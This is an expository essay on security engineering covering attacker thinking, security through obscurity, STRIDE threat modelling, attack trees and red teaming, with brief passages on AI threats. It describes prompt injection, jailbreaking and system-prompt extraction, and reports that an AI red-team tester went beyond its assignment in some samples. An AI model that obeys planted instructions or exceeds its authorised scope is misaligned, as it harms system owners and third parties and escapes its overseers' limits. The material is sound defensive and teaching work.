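# Thinking like an attacker and the failure of security through obscurity

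## The adversary and the two principles of security engineering

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. It applies to systems such as door locks, bank cards, ciphers, operating systems and, more recently, the safeguards that AI companies put around their models. Two principles guide the field. The first is to plan a defence by asking how an intelligent opponent would defeat it. The second is to expect the opponent to learn how the defence works, and to build one that holds anyway. The opposite practice is to rely on secrecy about a system's workings or flaws as a main defence. Engineers call this *security through obscurity*, usually as a criticism.

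Both principles assume an *adversary*, or *attacker*, someone who deliberately looks for the conditions under which a system fails. Engineers in every field promise that a system will work if its environment meets certain assumptions. A bridge, for example, will carry its traffic if the wind stays below some speed. Security differs, according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), because the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions".

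### Random failure and searched-for failure

Suppose a program mishandles one input in a billion. Someone who gives it a thousand ordinary inputs a day will wait about 2,700 years, on average, to see the fault. Among a million such users, the fault will appear about once a day, which is reliable enough for most purposes. But an attacker who finds the bad input can send it a thousand times a day, and the program will fail every time.

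If a fraction p of inputs causes a failure and inputs arrive at random, the chance of at least one failure in N inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to pN while pN is small. With p = 10⁻⁹ and one user's inputs for a year (N = 365,000), the chance is about 1 in 2,700. For an attacker who knows a bad input, the chance is 1, whatever p is. An attacker who doesn't know one has to find it, which may take little effort. Blind guessing at a thousand inputs a second finds a one-in-a-billion fault in just under twelve days on average, and an attacker who can read the code may not need to guess.

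Safety engineers can often estimate accident rates from past data and try to reduce the average loss over the inputs that actually arise. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes security as a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can inflict. Past data are less useful here because attackers change their methods, and a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

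Intel faced a real fault of this kind in 1994. Its Pentium processor used a lookup table of 2,048 entries for division, and five entries that should have held the value 2 held 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that about one in 9 billion values triggered the error. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, calculated that customers might encounter it every few days. The 2024 account mostly supports Intel's view, since only one person, the number theorist Thomas Nicely, appears to have noticed the bug in actual use, and IBM's analysis looks contrived to hit the numbers that trigger it. That seems a fair criticism of IBM's figure as an accident rate, but an attacker would deliberately choose those numbers too, and because the fault was deterministic, dividing a bad pair gave the wrong answer every time.

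In *Bug Attacks* (2008), Biham, Carmeli and Shamir showed how an attacker could exploit a similar fault in multiplication. They imagined a popular processor that multiplies one pair of numbers wrongly, perhaps in a single low-order bit. A 64-bit multiplier accepts 2¹²⁸ pairs, too many to test, and most will never come up on any machine. Yet an attacker who knew the bad pair could recover the secret keys of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, from any computer with that chip, unless its programmers had added countermeasures. In some cases the attacker would need only one encrypted message, chosen so that decrypting it triggers the faulty multiplication. Biham and colleagues knew of no such attack in practice, but their result shows that a chip could pass any realistic reliability test and still expose the secret keys on it.

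### Vulnerabilities, exploits and fixes

Most real attacks need less mathematics. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham compared ordinary engineering, where things go wrong by Murphy's law, with programming a computer controlled by a malicious opponent. One of their examples is a fraud against a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight, while its central computers were busy with other processing. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and stored the result on the card's magnetic strip, so that the cash machine, which held a copy of the key, could check the PIN the customer typed. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. He then taught other criminals the trick. Wear on the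 strip would be very unlikely to cause the same error, because it would have to change one valid account number into another and leave the encrypted PIN intact.

The lack of a link between the PIN and the account number was a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. The trick with the encoding machine was an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A *fix*, or patch, is a change that removes the vulnerability. The bank's fix was to process every withdrawal online. Nobody had broken the encryption, and Anderson and Needham report that attackers seldom bother to.

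A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no published fix. An *n-day* has a published fix but remains on machines that their operators have not yet updated. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, went from zero-day to n-day in October 2026. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before PHP's developers released fixed versions, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) describes mass patching worldwide, but Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass attack activity began shortly after the fixes came out and that many servers were running outdated versions. Defenders call the time between the publication of a fix and its installation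 on most machines the *patch gap*.

### The security mindset

The best-known description of how people find such flaws is *The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to post the ants to. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down. He had a similar reaction to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He proposed painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

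According to Schneier, engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He suspected that this outlook is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, though he praised a University of Washington course that was trying. Bellovin, in *Thinking About Security*, likewise finds that most people have great difficulty thinking like a criminal. The evidence for these claims is mainly the testimony of practitioners. In *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals about this quality, which had no agreed definition, and divided it into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether they matter. Such interviews can show how security people describe their work, but not whether the mindset makes systems safer. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, also objects that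 most engineers cannot follow the advice to "think like an attacker".

In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why problems like the ant farm matter even though the ants are harmless. He calls a failure harmless if an adversary can cause an odd result that does no direct damage. Felten worries that a clever adversary can combine several of these failures into something dangerous. His example is the address donotreply@donotreply.com, which companies put on emails they did not want customers to answer. The companies did not own that domain. Somebody registered it and began to receive everything sent there, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

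Felten argues that a company could have avoided this in two ways. It could have thought hard about what mail might reach the address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or it could have refused to send mail to a domain it did not control, without working out whether any harm would follow. The first way depends on being clever, and an attacker may be cleverer. The second means closing off every oddity, which takes time that a team could spend on known dangers, and Felten says only that security people do it when they can.

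Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, extends the argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would take something like 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find the first one, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program may find one anyway.

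The professional argues that security is hard more because of optimisation than because of the adversary. The philanthropist's conclusion, that it is hard because the programmer faces an opponent who may be smarter, is in the professional's view almost right. A program with no bad states is safe even from a genius. If it has very rare bad states, it is safe from chance but not from a process that selects for those states, whether or not that process involves ill will. Accountants who look for gaps in a tax code put it under the same kind of pressure, though most of them wish the treasury no harm.

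A commenter under Felten's post thought the distinction overblown. He wrote that good engineers already plan for the worst, and that over a few billion events chance is more devious than any human opponent. He has a point about a one-in-a-billion fault in a busy service, as the arithmetic above suggests, but not about Yudkowsky's kilobyte program, because no amount of traffic would reach the bad inputs. Another commenter gave a more practical example. Some document formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random 32-byte string, and a programmer may reasonably assume that the string will never appear inside the attachment. But if the software builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, an attacker who knows those values can predict the string and plant it in a file.

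### What the attacker knows

Whether that string is safe depends on what the attacker knows about how the software makes it. Thinking like an attacker therefore requires deciding what the attacker knows. Engineers record this in a *threat model*, which states what is protected, from whom, and what those attackers can know and do. The British bank's threat model, written or not, seems to have covered a thief who finds a card and has to guess the PIN, but it left out a cardholder who had an encoding machine and knew how the strip worked.

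The safe assumption is that the attacker knows the design. Attackers can buy the product and take it apart, and people who worked on it take their knowledge to other jobs. Underestimating what the attacker knows may lose the system, which is worse than the unnecessary work that comes from overestimating it. The first principle therefore leads to the second, known to cryptographers as Kerckhoffs's principle, which states that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. A *key* is a short secret, separate from the design, that its owner can easily replace if it leaks. For example, every locksmith knows how a common door lock works, so the householder relies on the particular shape of the metal key and can change the cylinder after losing it.

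Defenders can test both principles through *red teaming*, in which people or programs attack a defence with permission. A bank might pay a team to try to withdraw money with altered cards. If the team gets the design documents first, the exercise also tests whether the defence still works when attackers know its design.

Yudkowsky's best example shows both principles in one design decision. A programmer worries that an attacker will read the file that holds users' passwords. The response Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia is to hide the file, or to encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. At login the system hashes whatever the user types and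 compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type in. Weak passwords can still be guessed, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in the dialogue, but the defence no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

### Secrecy as the main defence and secrecy as a layer

A designer can still keep some details secret. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-656*, revised in October 2026, describes a protection mechanism "whose strength depends heavily on its obscurity", so that knowing its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat it. MITRE accepts obscurity as a small part of a layered defence, because it can make more work for an attacker, but calls it a significant risk as the primary protection.

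A designer can tell the two apart by imagining that the design becomes public. A login system that hashes its passwords would remain almost as secure. An online shop that keeps each price in a hidden field of the web page and trusts whatever value comes back would lose all its protection, because any customer could edit the field. MITRE includes reliance on hidden form fields in its list of real cases.

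Secret layers also add less protection than one might expect from their number. Suppose a programmer hides seven encryption keys in seven places on a disk, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. The chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million only if the discoveries were independent, and Yudkowsky points out that they are not. Someone who has found a way to read two of the keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly and can read the other five too, so the real chance of finding all seven may be close to one in ten.

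Developers of AI systems face the same choice with their *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop an AI system from helping with harmful acts. Examples include a chatbot's trained refusal to write ransomware, a filter that blocks such requests, and a ban on the account that sends them. A developer may keep the filter's rules private. This secrecy is an extra layer if the filter would still stop most people who had read the rules. Otherwise, the developer is relying on the secrecy itself, which lasts only until somebody works out the rules by trial and error.

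## Threat modelling: finding attacks from the design

*Threat modelling* means examining a system's design to find the attacks it will have to withstand, preferably before anyone has written the code. Some people use "threat model" to mean the attackers a team is trying to stop, but Microsoft used it to mean the attacks, as Shostack explained when he was in charge of threat modelling there. A team needs to know both, though Microsoft's method starts from the attacks.

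The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions. The team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it has done the job well enough.

### Drawing the system

Suppose a clinic wants to put its patient records online. Patients will log in through a browser to read their test results, and clerks will log in to add and correct entries. The engineers begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. *Threat Modeling*, a guide to Microsoft's method by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges), and data flows (the connections between these). Dotted lines mark the *trust boundaries*, where trusted parts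 of the system meet untrusted ones.

The clinic's first diagram has a web application, a database of records, and a log of who opened which record, with patients and clerks at the edges. Hernan and colleagues suggest looking for data that is written but never read. Nobody in this diagram reads the log, which means it won't help catch anyone, so the engineers add an auditor who reads it through the application.

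The main trust boundary runs between the application and everyone who connects to it over the internet. The engineers draw patients and clerks as plain boxes outside this boundary and leave out their browsers, because an attacker can write his own program and send the server whatever he likes. Larry Osterman, a Microsoft developer whom Shostack quotes, often had to tell his team that they still needed to check a value on the server after checking it on the customer's machine. The online shop that trusted a hidden price field had left out the server check.

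Other boundaries depend on decisions the clinic may not have made yet. If the database runs on the same machine as the application, the flow between them is fairly safe. If the clinic moves the database to another machine, that flow crosses a network and needs the same scrutiny as the patients' connections. Hernan and colleagues also tell designers to assume that attackers have the source code and the specifications, so the clinic can't assume nobody will guess how it numbers its records.

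### What can go wrong

For the second question, Microsoft's engineers use a list of six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. The list comes from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which defines a threat as any event, malicious or not, that could have an undesirable effect on a system. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *20 Years of STRIDE*, people outside Microsoft could not read the paper for more than a decade. Later guides paired each category with the security property it violates.

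| Category | Property at risk | Example in the clinic's service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A stranger logs in as a clerk, or puts up a copy of the login page to collect passwords |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Somebody deletes a penicillin allergy from a record |
| Repudiation: doing something and plausibly denying it | Non-repudiation | A clerk looks up a neighbour's results and says a colleague must have used her computer |
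| Information disclosure: seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | A patient changes the record number in the web address and reads another patient's results |
| Denial of service: making the system unusable | Availability | A flood of requests keeps patients and clerks out for a morning |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation | A patient sends a malformed request that makes the server run his own code |

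Hernan and colleagues chart which categories matter most for each kind of element. A process is open to all six. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation. Shostack adds repudiation for any data store that is a log, since a wrongdoer may want to delete the entries about himself.

The clinic's diagram now has three interactors, one process, two data stores and five data flows, counting each two-way connection once. The chart therefore gives the engineers 34 questions: 6 about the interactors, 6 about the application, 7 about the stores and 15 about the flows. Most of the answers will be dull, but the engineers might not have thought of some of the questions. For example, an attacker could mount a denial-of-service attack on the log by filling it with junk. Hernan and colleagues observe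 that a full database commonly stops accepting requests or overwrites old data. If the log overwrites old data, the attacker can erase evidence of what he did.

The categories overlap. A patient who takes control of the server has elevated his privilege, and can then tamper with records and read them. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. The scheme is useful in practice because each category has its own usual remedies, so an engineer who has put a threat in a category knows where to look for a fix.

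A clerk who sells a record is harder to classify. She logs in under her own name, and the application shows her what it shows any clerk. Kohnfelder and Garg list similar cases, such as rogue administrators and thieves with physical access to a machine, under threats that software cannot completely address. They say that customers also need policies and procedures against these threats. The clinic could let clerks open only the records of patients with appointments and have the auditor look for odd patterns, but some clerks will still need access to some records.

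### Deciding what to do and checking the result

Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, gives four ways to deal with a threat, in order of preference. The first is to redesign the system. The clinic could keep only the last two years of results on the online server, so an attacker who took it over would get less. The second is to use standard measures, such as having the server check on every request that the record belongs to the patient who asked for it. The third is to invent a new measure, but Shostack advises caution because naive approaches to security rarely work. The last is to accept the risk. The clinic might tolerate an occasional morning offline because patients can telephone.

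To check the result, the engineers compare the diagram with the finished code and confirm that somebody has considered every relevant category for every element and that each threat has a response. These checks don't prove that the system is secure. Hernan and colleagues point out that parts which are safe on their own may be unsafe together, often because joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. A records program that was safe on the clinic's internal network may face new threats once somebody connects it to the internet.

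### Attack trees

STRIDE gives the clinic a list of threats but doesn't show which an attacker would choose. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed starting from the attacker's goal and branching into the ways of reaching it. The branches of an OR node are alternatives, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. The branches of an AND node are steps the attacker must complete together, so the node costs the sum of its steps.

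Suppose an attacker wants to read one patient's record. He can bribe a clerk for 5,000, buy an exploit against the server for 10,000, or steal a clerk's password for 200 and get past the second login check, such as a code sent to the clerk's phone, for another 1,500. The last option is the cheapest, at 1,700.

The clinic responds by giving every clerk a hardware key, a small device that must be present at login, which raises the cost of the password branch to 20,000. Later, AI tools make it easier to find flaws in the server, and the price of the exploit falls to 2,000.

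| Way in | At first | With hardware keys | After AI cuts the cost of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a clerk | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Steal a password and pass the second check | 200 + 1,500 = 1,700 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Exploit the server | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| **Cheapest attack** | **1,700** | **5,000** | **2,000** |

The hardware keys added 18,300 to the cost of the password branch but only 3,300 to the cost of reading the record, because the attacker can turn to bribery instead. A device that raised the password branch to just over 5,000 would have protected the record equally well. Once the exploit becomes cheaper, reading the record costs only 300 more than it did before the clinic bought the keys. The clinic should then work on the server, but raising the cost of the exploit beyond 5,000 will add no protection unless the clinic also makes bribery more expensive.

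Schneier's own example is a safe. Without special equipment, the cheapest way to open it is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him. Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users worried about whether to choose a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit key, but the tree showed that the choice hardly mattered, because recording what somebody types is much easier than breaking either key.

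### What the costs leave out

The clinic's tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Adding a missing attack could lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it, so the figure at the top of the tree is at best an upper limit on what the attacker has to spend.

Adding up the steps of an AND node can also give too high a figure. The total is 1,700 only if the attacker has to pay separately for the password and the second check, but an attacker could use one fake login page to get both from the clerk. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's example, an attacker who found two hidden keys could probably find all seven.

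Costs also depend on who the attacker is. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book excerpt on attack trees, notes that such prices assume an attacker who hires other people. For a skilled attacker who can write the exploit himself, an estimate in hours may be more useful. A dishonest clerk doesn't need to bribe anyone. Schneier adds that attackers differ in their access and in the risks they will take, and that a graduate student curious about the system probably won't bribe anyone at any price.

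The tree also gives only the cost of obtaining a single record. A bribed clerk may hand over one file and then lose her nerve, while an exploit against the server may open every file in the clinic, and perhaps in every other clinic that runs the same software. At 10,000, the exploit is cheap for an attacker who wants a million records.

Finally, the numbers are mostly guesses. Shostack complained that DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft once added to its method, supplied numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation. A rough number can still be useful if the clinic asks how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. For example, with the hardware keys in place, bribery remains the cheapest attack in the tree whether the exploit costs 6,000 or 60,000.

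### Thinking like an attacker or like a chef

Someone has to think of the branches, and the usual advice is to think like an attacker. Shostack considers this advice useless to most engineers. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says these engineers don't know what matters to attackers, how attackers spend their days or how they approach a problem. He compares the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how to plan a menu or cook for a hundred diners in an hour, and repeating the advice won't teach them.

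He also thinks the advice does harm, because it implies that anyone who can't follow it should be embarrassed. Engineers at Microsoft were reluctant to admit that they couldn't. One who did admit it, in 2006, swore at Shostack and asked for something useful. The engineer added that if he was supposed to read a book about how attackers think, Shostack could write the features that customers were paying for.

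Engineers who do try to think like an attacker may get it wrong. In the 2016 post *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack cites President Obama's remark that tribal division in Libya was greater than American analysts had expected. Those analysts had billions of dollars and were studying a society that was not trying to hide. A programmer trying to imagine the priorities of a foreign military hacking unit has a much harder job.

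Engineers know their own software, so Shostack starts from that knowledge. Earlier versions of Microsoft's process had as many as eleven steps, and some required expert knowledge. One step was to list assets, which stalled engineers who worked on something like a graphics library. Most of the engineers had received at most two hours of training in recent years, but they can draw a diagram of their own program and go through a chart. Microsoft had previously asked teams to brainstorm, and found that this worked much better with some structure.

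John Kelsey, a cryptographer, defended the advice in a comment under Shostack's post. He wrote that designers usually like their systems and spend a lot of time thinking about why they are secure. When he worked as a consultant, he often found major problems just by sitting with a designer and asking why he couldn't do one thing or another. The designer often had all the information needed to find the attack but had not been looking for one.

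Shostack replied in *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He shared Kelsey's goal but doubted that many people can step outside their own designs, a problem he calls creator-blindness. He wrote that years of telling people to think like attackers had not helped. He learned to find mistakes in his writing by reading it aloud, and he thinks going through STRIDE element by element helps engineers in the same way.

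A checklist will also miss things. Shostack says Microsoft's chart concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he does not claim that it applies everywhere. People who compile a list from past flaws will tend to find more flaws of the same kind, and the list may not include a new sort of attack.

The chart doesn't cover motives either. Hernan and colleagues tell engineers to assume that somebody wants their data, even if they can't imagine why. That assumption justifies protecting the clinic's records, but it doesn't help the clinic decide how much to spend. A patient's former husband, a newspaper and a ransom gang would use different methods and spend very different sums to get the records. An attack tree needs this information, and Shostack agrees that defenders should consider what real attackers do.

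The Manifesto mostly agrees with Shostack. It warns against paying too much attention to adversaries and against the "Hero Threat Modeler", arguing that the work doesn't depend on a unique mindset. But it also recommends creativity and a team with varied viewpoints. The two approaches seem compatible in practice. Engineers can go through the chart first, and then somebody like Kelsey can ask them awkward questions.

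### How many threats people find

Most of this argument rests on experience, but Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) attempted some measurement. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, they watched 57 master's students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system. In the first two years, ten teams of three to five worked on a version without security controls. Two experts compared each team's report with a published catalogue of threats and calculated precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team found.

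Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. The typical team reported few false threats but missed nearly two-thirds of the real ones. Finding each correct threat took about 33 minutes, not counting the time to write it up. Four teams in a third year worked on a version with login and access controls and had similar results, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more. The students rated the method as fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, which is worrying if a project manager treats the finished list as complete.

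The experts counted a threat as correct only if they could match it to the catalogue. They would have marked a new attack as incorrect, so the study can't show whether STRIDE discourages people from finding such attacks. The study also had no comparison group working without STRIDE.

One finding suggests that the method helped. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after the STRIDE exercise. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, although their instructions had asked for it. Afterwards, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that time out and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real newspaper. But there were only four teams, and they had also had more time to think about the system.

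*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared two ways of using the method. Forty-five students in 22 small teams analysed a home-monitoring system. Some teams went through the diagram element by element, and others went through it interaction by interaction. Precision was 0.40 for the first group and 0.43 for the second, which was not a significant difference. An earlier experiment with larger teams had found 0.62 and 0.58.

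These figures are well below the 0.81 in the study by Scandariato and colleagues, but the marking was different. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students left out its description. One team listed 70 threats and got only 7 right. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure how many threats the teams missed. Students in both groups found few repudiation and elevation of privilege threats, perhaps because they did not understand how an attacker would cause them.

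Professionals may do better than students, but they have other difficulties. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) reported that organisations struggle to limit the exercise's scope, obtain system documentation and act on the results. Practitioners preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes. A brief exercise may be all that many teams can manage, and UK guidance on closing source code asks only for a short threat model.

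### Threat modelling by AI

If people miss most threats because there are too many to go through, software might help. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on two programs deliberately built with flaws for practice. One was a cloud application with 7 known vulnerabilities, and the other was a mock bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. They gave the programs' diagrams and descriptions, but not the lists of flaws, to Microsoft's rule-based tool and to ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5. For each tool, an expert then judged whether each known vulnerability matched a threat it had listed.

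In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. Given only a diagram of the bank, ThreMoLIA still covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. In its best configurations, ThreMoLIA covered all 10 flaws in the AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool covered none.

The result is impressive, but the test favoured long lists of threats, because Adamov and colleagues did not count threats that matched no known flaw. ThreMoLIA's best score for the bank also combined two runs. GPT-5 may have seen both programs during training, though the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. The 93% is not comparable with the students' 36%, because the 93% is a share of planted flaws and the 36% is a share of the threats in a catalogue.

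Other tests are less encouraging. In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025), three language models analysed 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. They proposed some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their work lacked an expert's depth and reliability. In *Auspex* (2025), security experts mostly agreed that an AI assistant improved threat modelling, but this finding reflects their opinion and doesn't measure the threats they would have missed.

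*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small, openly available models across 52 configurations, asking which STRIDE categories applied to six threats to 5G mobile networks. Models with extra training in telecommunications or security did not consistently beat general ones, and larger models usually, but not always, did better. Small models that can't sort threats into categories may be poor assistants, but the experiment provides little evidence of how many threats a leading model would find in a design.

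### Threat modelling for AI systems

AI systems also need threat models, and engineers have tried to adapt the old categories. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes contaminating a model's training data. Elevation of privilege becomes *jailbreaking*, which means finding an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three threat-modelling methods designed for AI on a real product, a small German company's system in which language models read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the threats they found using each method with a list of ten main risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. One of the ten risks did not apply to this system.

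All three methods identified the threats of leaked sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of the system. Two also identified prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email attachment. The method built most closely on STRIDE missed it, even though prompt injection is first on OWASP's list and an obvious danger for a program that reads strangers' emails. It seems the method missed this attack because its checklist did not include it.

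None of the methods identified the other five risks: flaws in components from outside suppliers, careless handling of a model's output, misinformation, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe) and leakage of the system prompt. The study covered only one product, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks.

Seven of the company's developers then read the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The developers rated all three methods lowest at finding threats that involve people as well as software. They had not used the methods, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would keep using them.

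The omission of the system prompt is directly relevant to security through obscurity. A system prompt is the text, usually hidden from users, in which a developer tells a model how to behave. Users can sometimes get the model to repeat it, so a team that put a password or an access rule there would be relying on nobody extracting it. None of the three methods led the researchers to ask what would happen if somebody did.

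## Red teaming: testing a defence by attacking it

The experiments with students suggest that threat modelling misses many attacks. Red teaming, which means attacking the system with its owner's permission, is a way to look for the rest.

### From war games to computers

The name "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises in which blue stood for Western forces and red for their opponents, after the flags of the Communist states. Engineers had a similar practice. In 1964 Walter Williams of NASA used "tiger team" for a group of specialists who hunt down every possible source of failure in part of a spacecraft. Those teams looked for causes of accidents, but by the 1970s people were using the term for groups that tried to break into computers on behalf of the owners.

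An early target was Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. The US Air Force wanted a research project to make Multics safer for its data centre in the Pentagon. Honeywell, which supplied the system, declined at first because it thought Multics was secure enough, so two Air Force officers set out to find evidence that it wasn't. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), described serious vulnerabilities in what was then the most secure operating system on the market.

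They also planted a *trap door*, a hidden way in, on the MIT machine where programmers developed Multics, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell (2002) explain in *Thirty Years Later* that they had made it harmless, though changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Their 1974 report hinted that it existed, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

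The armed forces continued to test their defences by attacking them. In 1984 the US Navy set up a unit called Red Cell to stage attacks on its own bases, and in 1997 the National Security Agency played the red team in an unannounced exercise that included mock cyber attacks. Companies now buy similar tests of their networks, and AI developers have borrowed the term "red teaming" for attacks on their own models.

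### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the clinic with the online patient records hires a team to attack them. The clinic first gives the testers written permission, so they have more legal protection than researchers who test a system uninvited. The document states which machines the testers may attack and what they must not do, such as altering a real patient's record. If the clinic rents its servers, it also needs the owner's agreement.

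The limits need to be explicit, especially if the tester is a program. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the AI tester went outside its assignment in about 12% of samples when its instructions did not address internet access, and in 0.4% when they explicitly forbade it.

Next, the clinic adds an invented patient to the database and sets the team the goal of reading her record. Everyone can then agree on whether the team succeeded, and no real patient loses any privacy.

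The clinic also has to choose how much access the attackers start with. It could give them only the web address (a black-box test) or hand over the diagrams and source code as well (a white-box test). A black-box team may spend most of its time learning things that a patient attacker would find out eventually. The clinic could also give the team a clerk's login, to see how much damage a bribed clerk could do. This may be the most useful test, because bribery was the cheapest attack in the clinic's attack tree once the clinic had bought hardware keys.

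As they work, the testers record what they try and when, including what fails. The clinic needs these notes to reproduce the attack and to compare the testers' actions with its own logs. Suppose that on the third day a tester logged in as an ordinary patient opens the invented patient's record, because the page never checks whose record it is showing.

The clinic's programmers add the missing check, and the testers try again. The original attack now fails, but they find the same fault in a second page, which prints results. Without the retest, the clinic would have considered the problem solved. The programmers then move the check to a single place that every request must pass through.

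If the clinic had mainly wanted a list of flaws, it would have ordered a *penetration test*. The testers would have covered as much of the service as they could and reported each flaw, whether or not it led to a patient's record. A red team needs only one way to reach its goal. The exercise also tests the defenders, so the clinic's manager might keep it secret from the technical staff to see whether they notice strangers in the system. People often use the two terms loosely, so a buyer should ask which kind of test a supplier is offering.

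It is difficult to test whether defenders will notice an attack without attacking them. Karger and Schell rehearsed their attack on an Air Force copy of Multics before trying it at MIT, and afterwards they erased the evidence. An alarm system would have had little time to react to a single isolated anomaly. In 2002 they complained that most evaluations of such systems replayed recorded attacks. They thought it would be more relevant to hire a skilled, well-funded attacker who was prepared to delete the logs.

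### What a result proves

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists and that somebody with the team's skill and starting access can use it. If the attack fails, another team, or the same team with more time and money, might still find a way in.

A red team's failure to find a flaw is more reassuring the more likely the team was to find one if it existed. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 50% chance that its service has a serious flaw, and that the team would find such a flaw 40% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to 37.5% (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, divided by 0.30 + 0.50). If the team would instead find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%, though the clean report might look identical in both cases.

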